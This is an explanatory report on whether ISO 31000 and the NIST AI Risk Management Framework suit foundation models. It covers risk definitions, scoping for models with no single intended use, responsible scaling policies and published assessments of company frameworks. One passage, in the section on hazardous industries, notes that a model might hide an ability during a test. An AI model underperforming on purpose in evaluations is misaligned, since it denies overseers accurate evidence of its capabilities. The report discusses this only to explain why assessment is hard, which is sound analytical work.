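# Whether General Risk Management Frameworks Such as ISO 31000 and the NIST AI RMF Can Be Technology-Agnostic for Foundation Models

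## What the frameworks ask for and what is different about foundation models

Risk management is how an organization identifies what might happen to it or because of it, judges how much that matters and decides what to do. Engineers, insurers and banks each developed their own methods. In 2009 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a single guideline for all of them, ISO 31000. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), intended as a similarly general guide for AI. Both are meant to be technology-agnostic, which means the same wording should apply whatever technology creates the risk or, in NIST's case, whatever kind of AI.

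Foundation models are a hard case for technology-agnostic risk management. A developer trains these large models, such as the language models behind chat assistants and coding agents, on broad data, and other people then adapt them to many tasks. Nobody has a full list of those tasks when training ends, and developers learn some of what a model can do only by testing it afterwards. Whether a general framework still works under these conditions depends a good deal on what it asks people to do.

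### ISO 31000

The current edition of ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), is sixteen pages long. In the scope clause, ISO states that the document offers a common approach to "managing any type of risk" and "is not industry or ...". ISO adds that organizations can apply the guidelines to any activity and customize them to their own context. It offers the text only as guidance that organizations can compare their practices against, and rules out using it for certification.

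ISO 31000 has three parts: principles, a framework and a process. The principles are that risk management should be part of ordinary decision-making, fit the organization, include the people with a stake in the outcome, respond to change and draw on the best available information. The framework is for senior management and covers commitment, roles, resources and periodic checks on whether the arrangement works. The process is what a risk team does with a particular risk. Most of the argument over foundation models concerns the process, which is easiest to follow with a conventional hazard, such as a tank of chlorine at a waterworks.

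The team starts by setting the scope, context and criteria. It decides what to assess (the tank and its pipework, say, but not the delivery trucks) and which surroundings matter, such as a school downwind. It also writes down its risk criteria, which it will use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. For the tank, one criterion might be a maximum yearly chance that a leak kills someone outside the fence. Under ISO 31000, the team sets these criteria before it estimates the risks, which makes it harder to adjust the criteria to fit the result.

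Risk assessment follows, in three steps. Identification means finding and describing what could happen, such as a corroded valve, a flood or a mistake during refilling. Analysis means working out how likely each event is, how bad the consequences would be and how well the existing controls work. The waterworks can estimate these fairly well because valves have failure records and chemists know how chlorine spreads. Evaluation means comparing the estimated risk with the criteria and deciding whether to leave things as they are, study the matter further or act. This term is confusing in AI, where "evaluation" usually means a test of what a model can or tends to do. Such a test is part of risk analysis, because it provides evidence about the size of a risk but doesn't settle whether the risk should be accepted.

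The team then treats the risk, to use ISO's term. The waterworks could avoid the risk by switching to another disinfectant, reduce it with a second valve, share it through insurance or accept it. The team compares the remaining risk, called the residual risk, with the criteria too, and treats it again if it is still too high. Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout.

The 2018 edition of ISO 31000 puts more emphasis on iteration than its predecessor did, so that a team can revise any stage of the process as it learns more. This suits foundation models because some of their properties are discovered only after release. The standard contains very little technique, so readers have to look elsewhere for ways to estimate the likelihood of a leak or any other event. It has no normative references (standards that a reader must apply alongside it), and the only entry in its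 bibliography is IEC 31010, a companion standard on assessment methods.

### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. A product that sells far better than planned is a risk in this sense. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which standards committees follow when they write about safety, defines risk more narrowly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

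The definitions also differ in whose losses count, which matters more than whether risk includes good outcomes. Under ISO 31000 the objectives belong to the organization, so harm to a stranger counts only if it affects one of those objectives, such as obeying the law, protecting the organization's reputation or not hurting people. ISO defines stakeholders broadly, to include anyone whom a decision affects or who believes that it does, but consulting people is a weaker duty than counting their losses. Suppose a model helps a fraudster empty the savings of several hundred pensioners, and nobody traces the fraud to the model. The effect on the developer's objectives could be close to nothing, but the harm counts in full under the safety definition.

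NIST's definition combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences, as safety standards do, but it keeps ISO's view that consequences can be positive or negative. The web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* gives the purpose as managing risks "to individuals, organizations, and society", which explicitly includes people outside the organization. Researchers who debate dangerous capabilities in foundation models nearly always use "risk" in the safety sense. An organization that uses ISO 31000 can adopt that sense, but it has to choose to make avoiding harm to others one of its objectives.

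### ISO's additions for AI

ISO runs a joint committee on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its sister body for electrical standards. In 2023 the committee published ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on AI risk for use with ISO 31000. According to an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026), the AI document mirrors the clause structure of ISO 31000:2018, with principles in clause 4, the framework in clause 5 and the process in clause 6. Where the committee added guidance specific to AI, it placed it after a reference to the corresponding ISO 31000 clause.

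Much of the concrete guidance is in the annexes. Annexes A and B list common objectives and sources of risk for AI, so a team doesn't have to identify risks from scratch. Annex C shows, by example, how the risk process lines up with the life cycle of an AI system. The committee evidently thought that the general wording needed a supplement for AI but that the general steps could stay as they were. The document is still general within the field of AI, because it has to cover systems as different as a credit-scoring formula, a camera that inspects welds and a language model with millions of users.

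ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and controls through which an organization directs its work on AI. The requirements include assessing and treating AI risks and assessing the effects of AI systems on individuals and society. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 offer guidance, whereas an outside auditor can certify that an organization meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate is evidence about the organization's management and does not show that any particular model is safe, just as a car factory with a certified quality system still needs to have its cars crash-tested.

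### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST wrote its framework as Congress directed in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary, "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". The first half explains how to think about AI risk and what makes a system trustworthy, including reliability, safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness. The second half, the Core, divides risk management into four functions, which NIST breaks down into categories and subcategories of outcomes.

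Govern covers accountability and policies across the organization, how staff raise concerns and how the organization deals with suppliers. Map covers the context of a particular AI system, including its purpose, its setting and the people it could affect, and the risks that arise there. Under Measure, the organization assesses those risks using tests, metrics and expert judgment. Under Manage, it sets priorities, chooses responses and decides whether development or deployment should go ahead. Govern applies throughout this work, while an organization can apply the other three functions to a specific system at a specific stage of its life.

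The NIST AI RMF functions match the ISO 31000 process only roughly, since Map already includes a first estimate of how likely and how large each impact is.

| Step in ISO 31000 | What the team settles | Nearest NIST function |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, context and criteria | What it is assessing and how much risk is acceptable | Map, within policies set under Govern |
| Identification | What could happen, and how | Map |
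| Analysis | How likely and how severe it would be | Measure, with a first estimate in Map |
| Evaluation | Whether the risk meets the criteria | Manage |
| Treatment | What to do about it | Manage |
| Consultation, monitoring and recording | Who takes part, what has changed and what to keep on file | All four |

NIST states the framework's ambition most clearly in *Appendix D*, a list of design goals, where it writes that the AI RMF should be "universally applicable to any AI technology" and to particular uses in context. This is a smaller claim than ISO's because it covers only AI, not every technology. In the executive summary, NIST argues that AI needs its own framework because its risks are "in many ways unique" compared with those of traditional software: training data can change unexpectedly, failures are hard to detect, and a system's effects depend on who operates it and in what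 social setting. NIST therefore treats software in general as too broad a category for one framework, but AI as narrow enough. Critics who want separate rules for foundation models make the same kind of argument within AI.

### Foundation models and the systems built on them

In the 2021 paper *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The word "foundation" indicates that such a model is unfinished. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a design for computing outputs from inputs. An AI system is the product or service built around one or more models. It includes the interface, standing instructions to the model, tools such as web search or code execution, filters on inputs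 and outputs, and logs.

The same model can pose different risks in different systems. In a chat window without tools, a model can at most describe how to break into a computer network. With a command line and an internet connection, it may be able to carry out the break-in. A flaw in the model, however, turns up in every product built on it, possibly thousands at once.

NIST's framework addresses risk at the level of the AI system, which it defines as an engineered or machine-based system that can generate outputs "for a given set of objectives". This definition easily covers an AI assistant that sorts hospital patients by urgency, but it is an awkward fit for a foundation model on its own, because whoever builds on the model will set many of the objectives, and the model's developer may never learn what they are.

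Several organizations usually stand between the developer and the user. In the hospital's case, the developer trains the model and a cloud company hosts it. A software firm adapts it to medical records and sells the assistant, the hospital deploys it, and a nurse uses it. The patient is at the end of the chain and has probably not agreed to any of this. NIST calls the organizations and people with an active part in this life cycle "AI actors", a term it takes from the OECD. Each actor can run a sound risk process on its own part. But the developer, which knows the training data and test results, has never seen the ward, and the hospital cannot inspect the training, so both can miss a risk that arises from how their work combines. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, it may not know who the next actor is.

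Every step of the ISO process is harder for a model than for the chlorine tank. The waterworks knows what is in its tank and what chlorine does to people, but a model's developer has to find out what the model can do. This is done partly by elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the model's full ability in a test. Someone may find a better prompt six months after release, which adds to the list of possible events even though the weights have not changed. A model also lacks the tank's defined purpose and the fence around it. When the developer must decide whether to release a new model, it has no failure record of its own.

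### Three claims in one word

People who call a framework technology-agnostic can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

*Applicability* is the claim that an organization can follow the framework's process for any technology. The claim would be false if some step required something that a technology lacks, such as a single intended use. ISO 31000's scope clause makes this claim for all risks, and Appendix D of the NIST AI RMF makes it for all AI.

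*Sufficiency* is the claim that an organization manages the risk well if it follows the process without adding steps. Neither ISO nor NIST claims this. ISO expects users to customize its guidelines, and NIST wants its framework to be non-prescriptive and to "illustrate the need for additional, improved resources". Sufficiency is also hard to test, because someone can always argue that a good model evaluation is just competent "analysis", and by that reasoning no step is ever an addition. A workable test is whether a careful reader of the general text alone would take the step. The instruction "analyze the likelihood" would lead such a reader toward testing a model, but it would hardly lead anyone to fine-tune the model first to check whether an ability that seems absent is only hidden.

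*Stability* is the claim that the text need not change as technology changes. NIST rejects it for the AI RMF in Appendix D, which calls the framework a "living document" that NIST should readily update as technology and understanding change. The claim is more plausible for ISO 31000. When ISO revised the 2009 edition in 2018, it listed the main changes as a review of the principles, more emphasis on leadership and iteration, and a streamlined text. None of these concerns a particular technology, although cloud computing and deep learning both spread between the two editions. But ISO 31000 has almost no technical content that could go out of date, so its stability is weak evidence for sufficiency and perhaps counts slightly against it.

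People who disagree about whether ISO 31000 works for foundation models can both be right, because defenders usually mean that the standard can be applied to these models, while critics usually mean that it is not sufficient.

### Where the two texts stand in 2026

ISO and NIST are both revising their frameworks. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 in 2023 and now marks it as due for revision. The revision project began on 11 October 2024, according to *Risk management* from DIN, the German standards body. The third edition was a committee draft by January 2026, and comments on it closed on 1 March, according to *Risk management* from ISS, the Serbian standards body. In June 2026 ISO still listed the draft at that stage, which normally leaves a wider vote among national members before publication. The catalogue summary for the new edition repeats both scope claims word for word, but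 it also still refers to "ISO 31000:2018". ISO may just have copied the old summary, so the repetition is weak evidence of what the committee will keep. The committee has a formal liaison with the joint committee on AI, and ISO gives each access to the other's documents.

AI RMF 1.0 is still the current version of NIST's framework, but NIST is revising it, according to a notice on its site. In slides of 27 March, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among work still to come. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST may well make technical changes at the same time, but that instruction has little to do with technical change, so the revision alone is not evidence that the framework no longer suits foundation models. So far NIST has put its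 technology-specific material into profiles, which are separate documents that apply the framework's general outcomes to one setting or technology, including one for generative AI in 2024.

Even the NIST AI RMF's name may be temporary. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. By the next day, NIST had renamed its AI program the "SI Program", but the contact address on the program's page still belonged to the "NIST AI RMF Team".

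## The argument that one risk process serves every technology

A foundation model differs from a chlorine tank in nearly every way that matters to a risk team, but there is a serious argument for putting both through the same process. It has five premises:

1. Whatever the technology, someone has to find the risks, estimate them, judge whether they are acceptable and treat the ones that aren't. The general process consists of these steps.
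2. The frameworks tell users to tailor the process to their own setting, and the detail that a particular technology needs comes in that way.
3. Text about one technology goes out of date when the technology changes, and AI changes quickly.
4. An organization with one vocabulary for all its risks can compare AI risks with the rest and decide where to spend money and attention.
5. Hazardous industries have used and corrected these methods for decades, so an AI company that invents its own will probably end up with something weaker.

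If all five premises hold, a separate process for foundation models would be mostly wasted effort and could make things worse. Different people argue for different premises. ISO and NIST rely on tailoring, legal scholars debate how rules age, and the comparison with hazardous industries comes mainly from critics of AI companies. Some of these people accept one premise and reject another.

### Steps and tailoring

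The premise about steps is close to a truism, since it is hard to imagine managing a risk without finding it first. There is also some evidence for it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson that found five steps common to most industries: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring. The review predates ISO 31000 by four years, so the industries can't have copied the steps from that standard, though they may have copied from one another.

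Whether the steps must follow one order is less obvious. Under ISO 31000, a team chooses its risk criteria during planning. Campos and colleagues move that choice into analysis because the right measure may depend on the kind of risk, such as money lost for cyberattacks and deaths for biological weapons. A developer following their scheme still sets the limit before measuring a model against it, so the scheme reorders ISO's process but remains consistent with it.

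The argument depends more on tailoring, because steps this general leave almost everything open. The waterworks can tailor the process because it knows the tank, the chemical and the school downwind. Tailoring is also possible for many older AI products. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that systems for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person. They therefore raise similar worries about fairness, transparency and accountability, and a rule that covers all of them can still include some specific requirements.

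A general-purpose model might write children's stories in one product, draft contracts in another and fix code in a third. According to Wang and colleagues, these uses mostly share technical features, such as the size of the model and the computing power behind it, and neither is a good guide to harm. Rules for the model itself therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They are writing about law, but a developer using a voluntary framework has the same difficulty. If NIST tells the developer to consider the context, there are thousands of them, and the developer doesn't control most of them.

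The legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer reached a similar view in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). They argued that full risk management of the model itself is nearly impossible, and that the duty should apply to high-risk uses of the model instead. The premise that one process serves every technology would then hold for a hospital that deploys an assistant, but not for the developer deciding whether to release the underlying model. Some risks also cannot be left to the deployer, because someone who wants a model's help with a chemical weapon will not carry out a risk assessment first.

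### Whether general text ages better

Hacker, Engel and Mauer also make the legal case for technology-neutral rules. Legislators write these rules in general terms, and agencies and courts adapt them to each technology. They admit that nobody can affirm or refute this case in general.

Wang and colleagues agree that neutrality should be the default. They cite the example of the European Union, which wrote its legislation on genetically modified crops around one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers then turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. The resulting crops fall outside the legislation, though they may be just as risky or riskier. In AI, a threshold for computing power could similarly miss a misinformation bot that needs little computing power and catch a large climate model that threatens nobody.

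Evasion matters less for ISO 31000, because it is voluntary, but obsolescence matters just as much. Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that these problems come more from precise rules than from naming a technology. For example, a law could require language models to have output filters that achieve a stated goal. This law would name a technology but leave the method open, so it might last quite well. Wang and colleagues expect such laws to be uncommon, because legislators usually choose technology-specific rules because they want numbers that are easy to check.

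General text can also become outdated without anyone noticing if its authors had a particular technology in mind. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill that defines AI broadly enough to include content generators, yet requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. This requirement makes sense for a credit-scoring formula with a few dozen inputs, but very little sense for a model trained on much of the internet. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly address narrow AI systems. Both standards date from 2023, so text that covers "AI" in general can become outdated within a few years.

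Wang and colleagues defend technology-neutral rules, but would allow rules based on a model's technical properties when neutral rules are demonstrably impractical, when the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and when the benefits outweigh the harms. Catastrophic misuse of a foundation model is an obvious candidate for such rules, because a remedy afterwards may come too late.

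### A shared vocabulary

Two of NIST's design goals for the AI RMF are to provide a common language for discussing AI risk within and between organizations and with the public, and to fit into an organization's wider risk management. A hospital board, for example, already weighs infection, fire and ransomware against each other, and it can deal with an AI assistant more sensibly if the report on the assistant uses the same terms.

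Without a common language, AI companies give different names to what is essentially one kind of document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists "preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy", "frontier safety framework" and several more. An outsider has to work out that the documents are comparable before comparing them.

But different fields can use the same term to mean different things. Ziosi and colleagues note that "threat modelling" in cybersecurity means identifying threats *to* a system, while people in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) sometimes use it for threats *from* the system to others. A security team and a model safety team could both report that they had finished threat modelling after doing completely different work.

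A shared vocabulary also allows only limited comparison between risks. Wang and colleagues observe that copyright law and the control of weapons of mass destruction have separate experts, with different priorities and tolerance for risk. A general-purpose model raises both kinds of problem. Listing both in one risk register may help a board see that they exist, but it gives the board no way to weigh a copied novel against a small chance of a chemical attack.

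### Borrowing from hazardous industries

Under responsible scaling policies, AI developers promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. In 2023 Siméon Campos of the research organization SaferAI criticized these policies for departing from established risk management. He and his colleagues developed the criticism in their 2025 paper, where they found it striking that company policies generally neither build on the risk management literature nor refer to it. They wrote that the policies lack a well-defined limit on acceptable risk, a quantitative or at least semi-quantitative risk estimate, and a systematic search for risks. The missing limit worries them most, because without one the risk can keep rising as models improve while each new safeguard looks reasonable by itself.

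Others have found the same gap. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares Anthropic's policy with UK government guidance and recommends above all that companies define risk thresholds that others can verify. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk and for linking a model's capabilities to it.

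Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to refine the idea of these policies, defended them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He argued that even an early policy such as Anthropic's reduces risk, because it creates urgency about key protective measures and makes a pause more likely if the company can't put them in place quickly enough. He was not replying directly to Campos, and he did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. The two positions are compatible, because a policy that leaves out half of what a nuclear engineer would expect can still be better than no policy.

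Stelling and colleagues, who include Campos, measured the gap by scoring the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from the 2025 paper, which drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%. The scores cover companies' written commitments, not what they do or how well they do it. They also don't show that the departures are dangerous, because the criteria are based on the established practice that Campos wanted companies to follow.

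The differences between criteria are more informative than the totals. The combined best practice reaches 75% for risk governance, meaning who decides, who checks and who can object, but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest as one explanation that companies can copy governance from other industries, while methods for analyzing frontier AI risks may still be under development. If so, the general approach transfers well to organizing people but less well to estimating what a model might do. The evidence is only suggestive, because the governance criteria may be easier to meet.

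The same paper contains a good reply to the appeal to experience. Aviation and nuclear power improved by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that frontier AI may not allow this, because some harms could be global or irreversible and abilities may arrive before the safeguards do. A model might also hide an ability during a test, which a mechanical part cannot do. They conclude that AI needs more proactive risk management than those industries, though they don't suggest ignoring them. Still, a method's good record in industries that could learn from accidents is weaker evidence that it will work in a field where a single accident may cause unacceptable harm.

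Another problem with using this experience to defend technology-agnostic text is that much of what Campos and colleagues admire is technology-specific practice within a general process. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is an aviation regulator's rule for aircraft. Nuclear engineers likewise have a detailed method for tracing how a fault could lead to a disaster. The general process therefore probably does not deserve credit for all of the results.

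### A text that decides little

An obvious objection is that ISO 31000 specifies so little that it would fit any technology, so its fit with foundation models is no achievement. Suppose one developer requires its model to have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack, while a second requires its model to be no riskier than its rival's latest model. Both have set criteria before estimating the risk, as ISO asks, but the general steps provide no basis for judging which criterion is better.

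Supporters of a single risk process usually reply that a top-level standard is meant to decide little. In the layers that Ziosi and colleagues describe, ISO 31000 gives the overall process, product standards such as ISO 14971 for medical devices apply it to one class of product, IEC 31010 helps a team choose its techniques, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 addresses safety throughout. A pacemaker manufacturer doesn't consult ISO 31000 to learn how a battery fails. NIST takes the same position when it describes the AI RMF as non-prescriptive.

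The reply is good, though limited. It also shows that the general text has substance, because the criticism of AI companies depends on it. A reader needs no knowledge of neural networks to notice that a company has never said how much risk it will accept. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, all twelve companies scored below 25% on this, and most scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. The general process is therefore useful for catching missing steps, but much less useful for catching steps done badly, which takes knowledge of the technology.

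But the reply works only if somebody has written the lower layers, as they have for pacemakers. For foundation models, the questions are how much is missing and whether it can be added without changing the layers above.

### Counting the open problems

Ziosi and colleagues published the nearest thing to an inventory in April 2026, a literature review organized by the stages of ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, from planning to mitigation. For each stage, they describe what the standards recommend, what companies do and what frontier AI makes difficult, and list unresolved questions. They label each question as a lack of scientific or technical consensus, as misalignment with or a challenge to established risk management, or as poor implementation of practices that people already agree on.

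They keep ISO's structure but give priority to Guide 51, the safety guide, for content. They also replace ISO's term "treatment" with "mitigation" to exclude options that don't reduce the harm, such as transferring or accepting a risk.

The full text contains 39 problems:

| Stage | Misalignment or challenge | Poor implementation | No consensus | No label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
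| Identification | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Analysis | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mitigation | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| **Total** | **18** | **12** | **8** | **1** | **39** |

Twenty of these problems have little to do with whether the text should be general or specific. The twelve implementation problems would remain under either kind of text, because the difficulty is getting organizations to act. The eight without consensus need research to find methods before a standards committee can specify them. Five of the eight are in analysis, which fits the low ceiling that Stelling and colleagues found there.

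The remaining eighteen, the largest group, are classed as misalignment, which covers two situations. In one, companies have departed from a standard that may be perfectly sound, for example by setting limits on a model's capabilities where a safety engineer would set limits on harm. In the other, the technology makes the standard hard to apply, as when nobody can say where one organization's system ends and the next one's begins. Only a few of the eighteen seem to be mainly about companies departing from a standard. In most of the rest, the difficulty is with a particular technique or safeguard, such as a method engineers developed to find hazards in systems with clear boundaries, and the step it serves in the general framework still makes sense.

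The tally can't show that ISO's structure is right for foundation models, because Ziosi and colleagues adopted that structure before they started sorting. A problem that fitted none of the stages would have had no category. They also left out consultation, monitoring and record-keeping to keep the work manageable. The numbers depend on how finely they divided the questions. They warn that the list is illustrative and that a stage with few problems may just be poorly understood. Evaluation, with four problems, could be such a stage.

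There is also no comparable count for medical devices or nuclear power, so nobody can say whether eighteen is a lot. Ziosi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither existing risk management standards nor AI safety practices are sufficient alone for frontier AI. This conclusion applies as much to the methods that AI companies have developed for themselves as to the standards.

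## Setting the scope when a model has no single intended use

Setting the scope is the first step in the risk process, and a team may never return to what it leaves out. If the waterworks leaves out the delivery trucks, it can manage its valves carefully and still have a leak at the gate. Most scope questions are written for a product with a purpose, so they are a good test of whether the general process applies to foundation models at all.

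### What a team has to write down

In the Map function of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organization documents the system's intended purposes, its types of users and their expectations, where they will use it, the laws and norms that apply there, and its possible effects on individuals, society and the planet (Map 1.1). It also specifies the "targeted application scope" (Map 3.3) and covers components from other suppliers (Map 4.1). After completing the function, the organization should know enough to make a first decision on whether to build or deploy the system.

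ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014) has the team first identify the likely users, including vulnerable consumers, and others whom the product affects. The team then identifies the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, and only then the hazards. Intended use means use in line with the information that comes with the product or, if there is none, with generally understood patterns of use. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a chair maker must consider people who stand on chairs to change a light bulb, even if the leaflet mentions only sitting.

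This definition may not cover crime. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, explains that medical-device standards have a separate category of "abnormal use", which includes sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. The institute's examples include a hospital technician who switches off a respirator's alarms. A model developer that borrowed this distinction might leave deliberate attackers out of its scope, even though they are among the most predictable users of a capable model.

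### Company A and Bank B

The answers to questions about scope depend heavily on who is asking, as a hypothetical example shows. Company A sells access to a language-and-image model through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Bank B uses the model to build a customer-service assistant that answers questions about accounts and reads photographs of letters that customers upload. The assistant can look up a balance but cannot move money.

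| Scope question | Bank B, for its assistant | Company A, for its model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answering questions about accounts, cards and fees | Writing, coding, reading images and whatever else customers build |
| Users | B's customers, some of them elderly or in debt, and call-centre staff | Developers with an account, and their users, most of whom A cannot identify |
| Operating conditions | B's app and website, with read-only access to account records and a human to take over | Any product, language or set of tools that A's terms allow |
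| Boundary | The assistant, its instructions, the records it reads and A's model as a bought component | The model, the API and A's filters, and perhaps versions that customers have modified |
| Affected people | Customers, joint account holders and people named in the letters | Potentially anyone, including people who never use the model |
| Foreseeable misuse | Fraudsters posing as customers, or customers treating its answers as investment advice | Fraud, harassment, malware, help with weapons and uses that nobody has thought of yet |

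B can complete its column almost as it would for a new telephone banking service. The main difference is that B can't inspect one of the components. B also can't rely on A's test results as they stand. *SAGE* (2025) illustrates how the same self-harm test can come out differently for a plain model and for a cooking assistant built on one, so B has to test its own assistant in the setting where it will be used. A careful reader of the general text would probably do that anyway, because NIST's Measure function includes testing in conditions similar to deployment.

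A's column is realistic. *Stronger Together* (2023) includes documentation for a general language model that lists the general public first among its direct users. The people affected include anyone the model refers to, anyone exposed to its outputs or to decisions based on them, and anyone whose work is in the model. By contrast, Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard from the engineering body IEEE that uses self-driving cars as an example and names pedestrians, taxicab unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates, among others. That list is long, but a manufacturer could contact representatives of every group on it. A list that includes nearly everyone does little to help A decide whom to consult.

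NIST anticipated part of this problem. *Map*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies the framework, advises organizations to expect that people will reuse, repurpose and possibly misuse widely deployed AI tools, whatever their intended use. It also raises the question of whether the context is narrow enough to manage, and suggests considering a "no-go" decision if mapping the risk is "prohibitively difficult". Company A could follow this guidance exactly and conclude that it shouldn't release the model. In that sense the framework applies to A, but developers of general-purpose models have evidently not drawn this conclusion, and the text gives them little help if they decide to release.

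### Whether breadth is the real difficulty

The argument that broad capabilities defeat the scope step runs roughly as follows:

1. To set a scope, a team needs a list of uses, or at least of types of use.
2. A model with broad capabilities has too many uses to list, and customers will invent more after its release.
3. The developer therefore can't finish the scope, and every later step inherits the gap.

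A foundation model has too many uses to list, but a scope may not need such a list, because suppliers of other versatile products manage without one. A power company doesn't know what its customers will plug in, and the maker of an operating system can't foresee every program that people will run on it.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how regulators handle chemicals and food additives that have many uses. Under EU law, suppliers of certain chemicals that can be used to make bombs, such as ammonium nitrate, must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. US makers of food additives must give food producers directions for keeping within safe limits. Neither kind of supplier has to list every possible use of its product.

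Models are also not unusual in serving both good and bad ends. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives the example of copywriting, which can help a company with its internal communications or a propagandist with disinformation. It adds that the harmfulness of what a model does may depend almost entirely on context that is invisible during development. The harmfulness of fertilizer may likewise depend on context that its manufacturer cannot see. Models have many more firms between the developer and the public, but this is also a difference of degree. Williams and colleagues cite Microsoft figures showing that its Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 customer organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

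The operating system is probably the closest comparison to a foundation model. It will run a harmful program as readily as a useful one, but somebody needs the skill to write the program, whereas a model can supply that skill as well. Textbooks also supply skill, so the difference is arguably one of degree, but it is very large because a model supplies skill faster and to people who would never finish a textbook.

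If foundation models differ in kind from other products with many uses, the difference more likely lies in what the supplier knows than in the breadth of uses. A chemical company can base its scope on its product's properties, which are the same in every factory, and leave many of the uses open. Company A has no equivalent data sheet because it has yet to discover some of its model's abilities. Bank B knows its own use and can test the model for it. Company A lacks a full list of both uses and properties, and the model's breadth explains only the missing list of uses.

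### Scoping by capability

If A could describe what its model can do, it could start from there, as the chemical company does. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) recommended this sort of early, broad assessment of uses and misuses for multi-purpose AI, because changes are easier and cheaper before anyone markets a specific application.

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, later included the idea in a supplement to NIST's framework, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). It keeps Map 1.1 but tells developers to identify foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses even when a model has no specific intended purpose. The word "abuses" covers deliberate attacks. Developers should also consider what the model could gain from other companies' systems, such as access to tools.

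For Company A, this would replace thousands of products with a manageable list of its model's abilities, such as writing persuasively in many languages, finding flaws in software and reading photographed documents. For each ability, A would ask who could use it to do harm, and with which tools. The general instruction to document "intended purposes" would hardly have led A to do this, so the Berkeley team has added a step, though it fits under an existing heading.

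The drawback of A is that it leaves out the setting in which people use the model. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) describes capability evaluation as a proxy for the harm people experience, because that harm also depends on users and institutions. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticizes tests of isolated prompts and responses on similar grounds. The most concrete evidence comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. The dominant patterns involved deployment, institutional practice, interaction design and misuse. According to the study, a model could pass every benchmark and still do severe harm in a school that had not configured it for the pupils' age.

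A collection of past incidents will contain few rare catastrophes, so the study is weak evidence against scoping by capability when the concern is a biological weapon, where the attacker's lack of skill may be the main obstacle and the model's abilities matter a great deal. Knowing those abilities is much less useful for assessing the risk to a lonely teenager talking to a companion app, so someone closer to the teenager has to do part of the scoping.

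Placing a system in a legal category, such as a sector or risk class, settles many scope questions at once. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model doesn't fit neatly into one category, and that companies have an incentive to argue for whichever category brings the lightest duties.

### Finding context in use and contracts

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, suggest that a developer can recover some context, for example from its own use of the model. If A's engineers use the model to write A's software, A knows who they are, which machines the model can reach and what permissions it has. A can then define the scope of this use as completely as B can for its assistant. Doing so is worthwhile because internal use may itself create severe risks, but A learns little about its customers this way.

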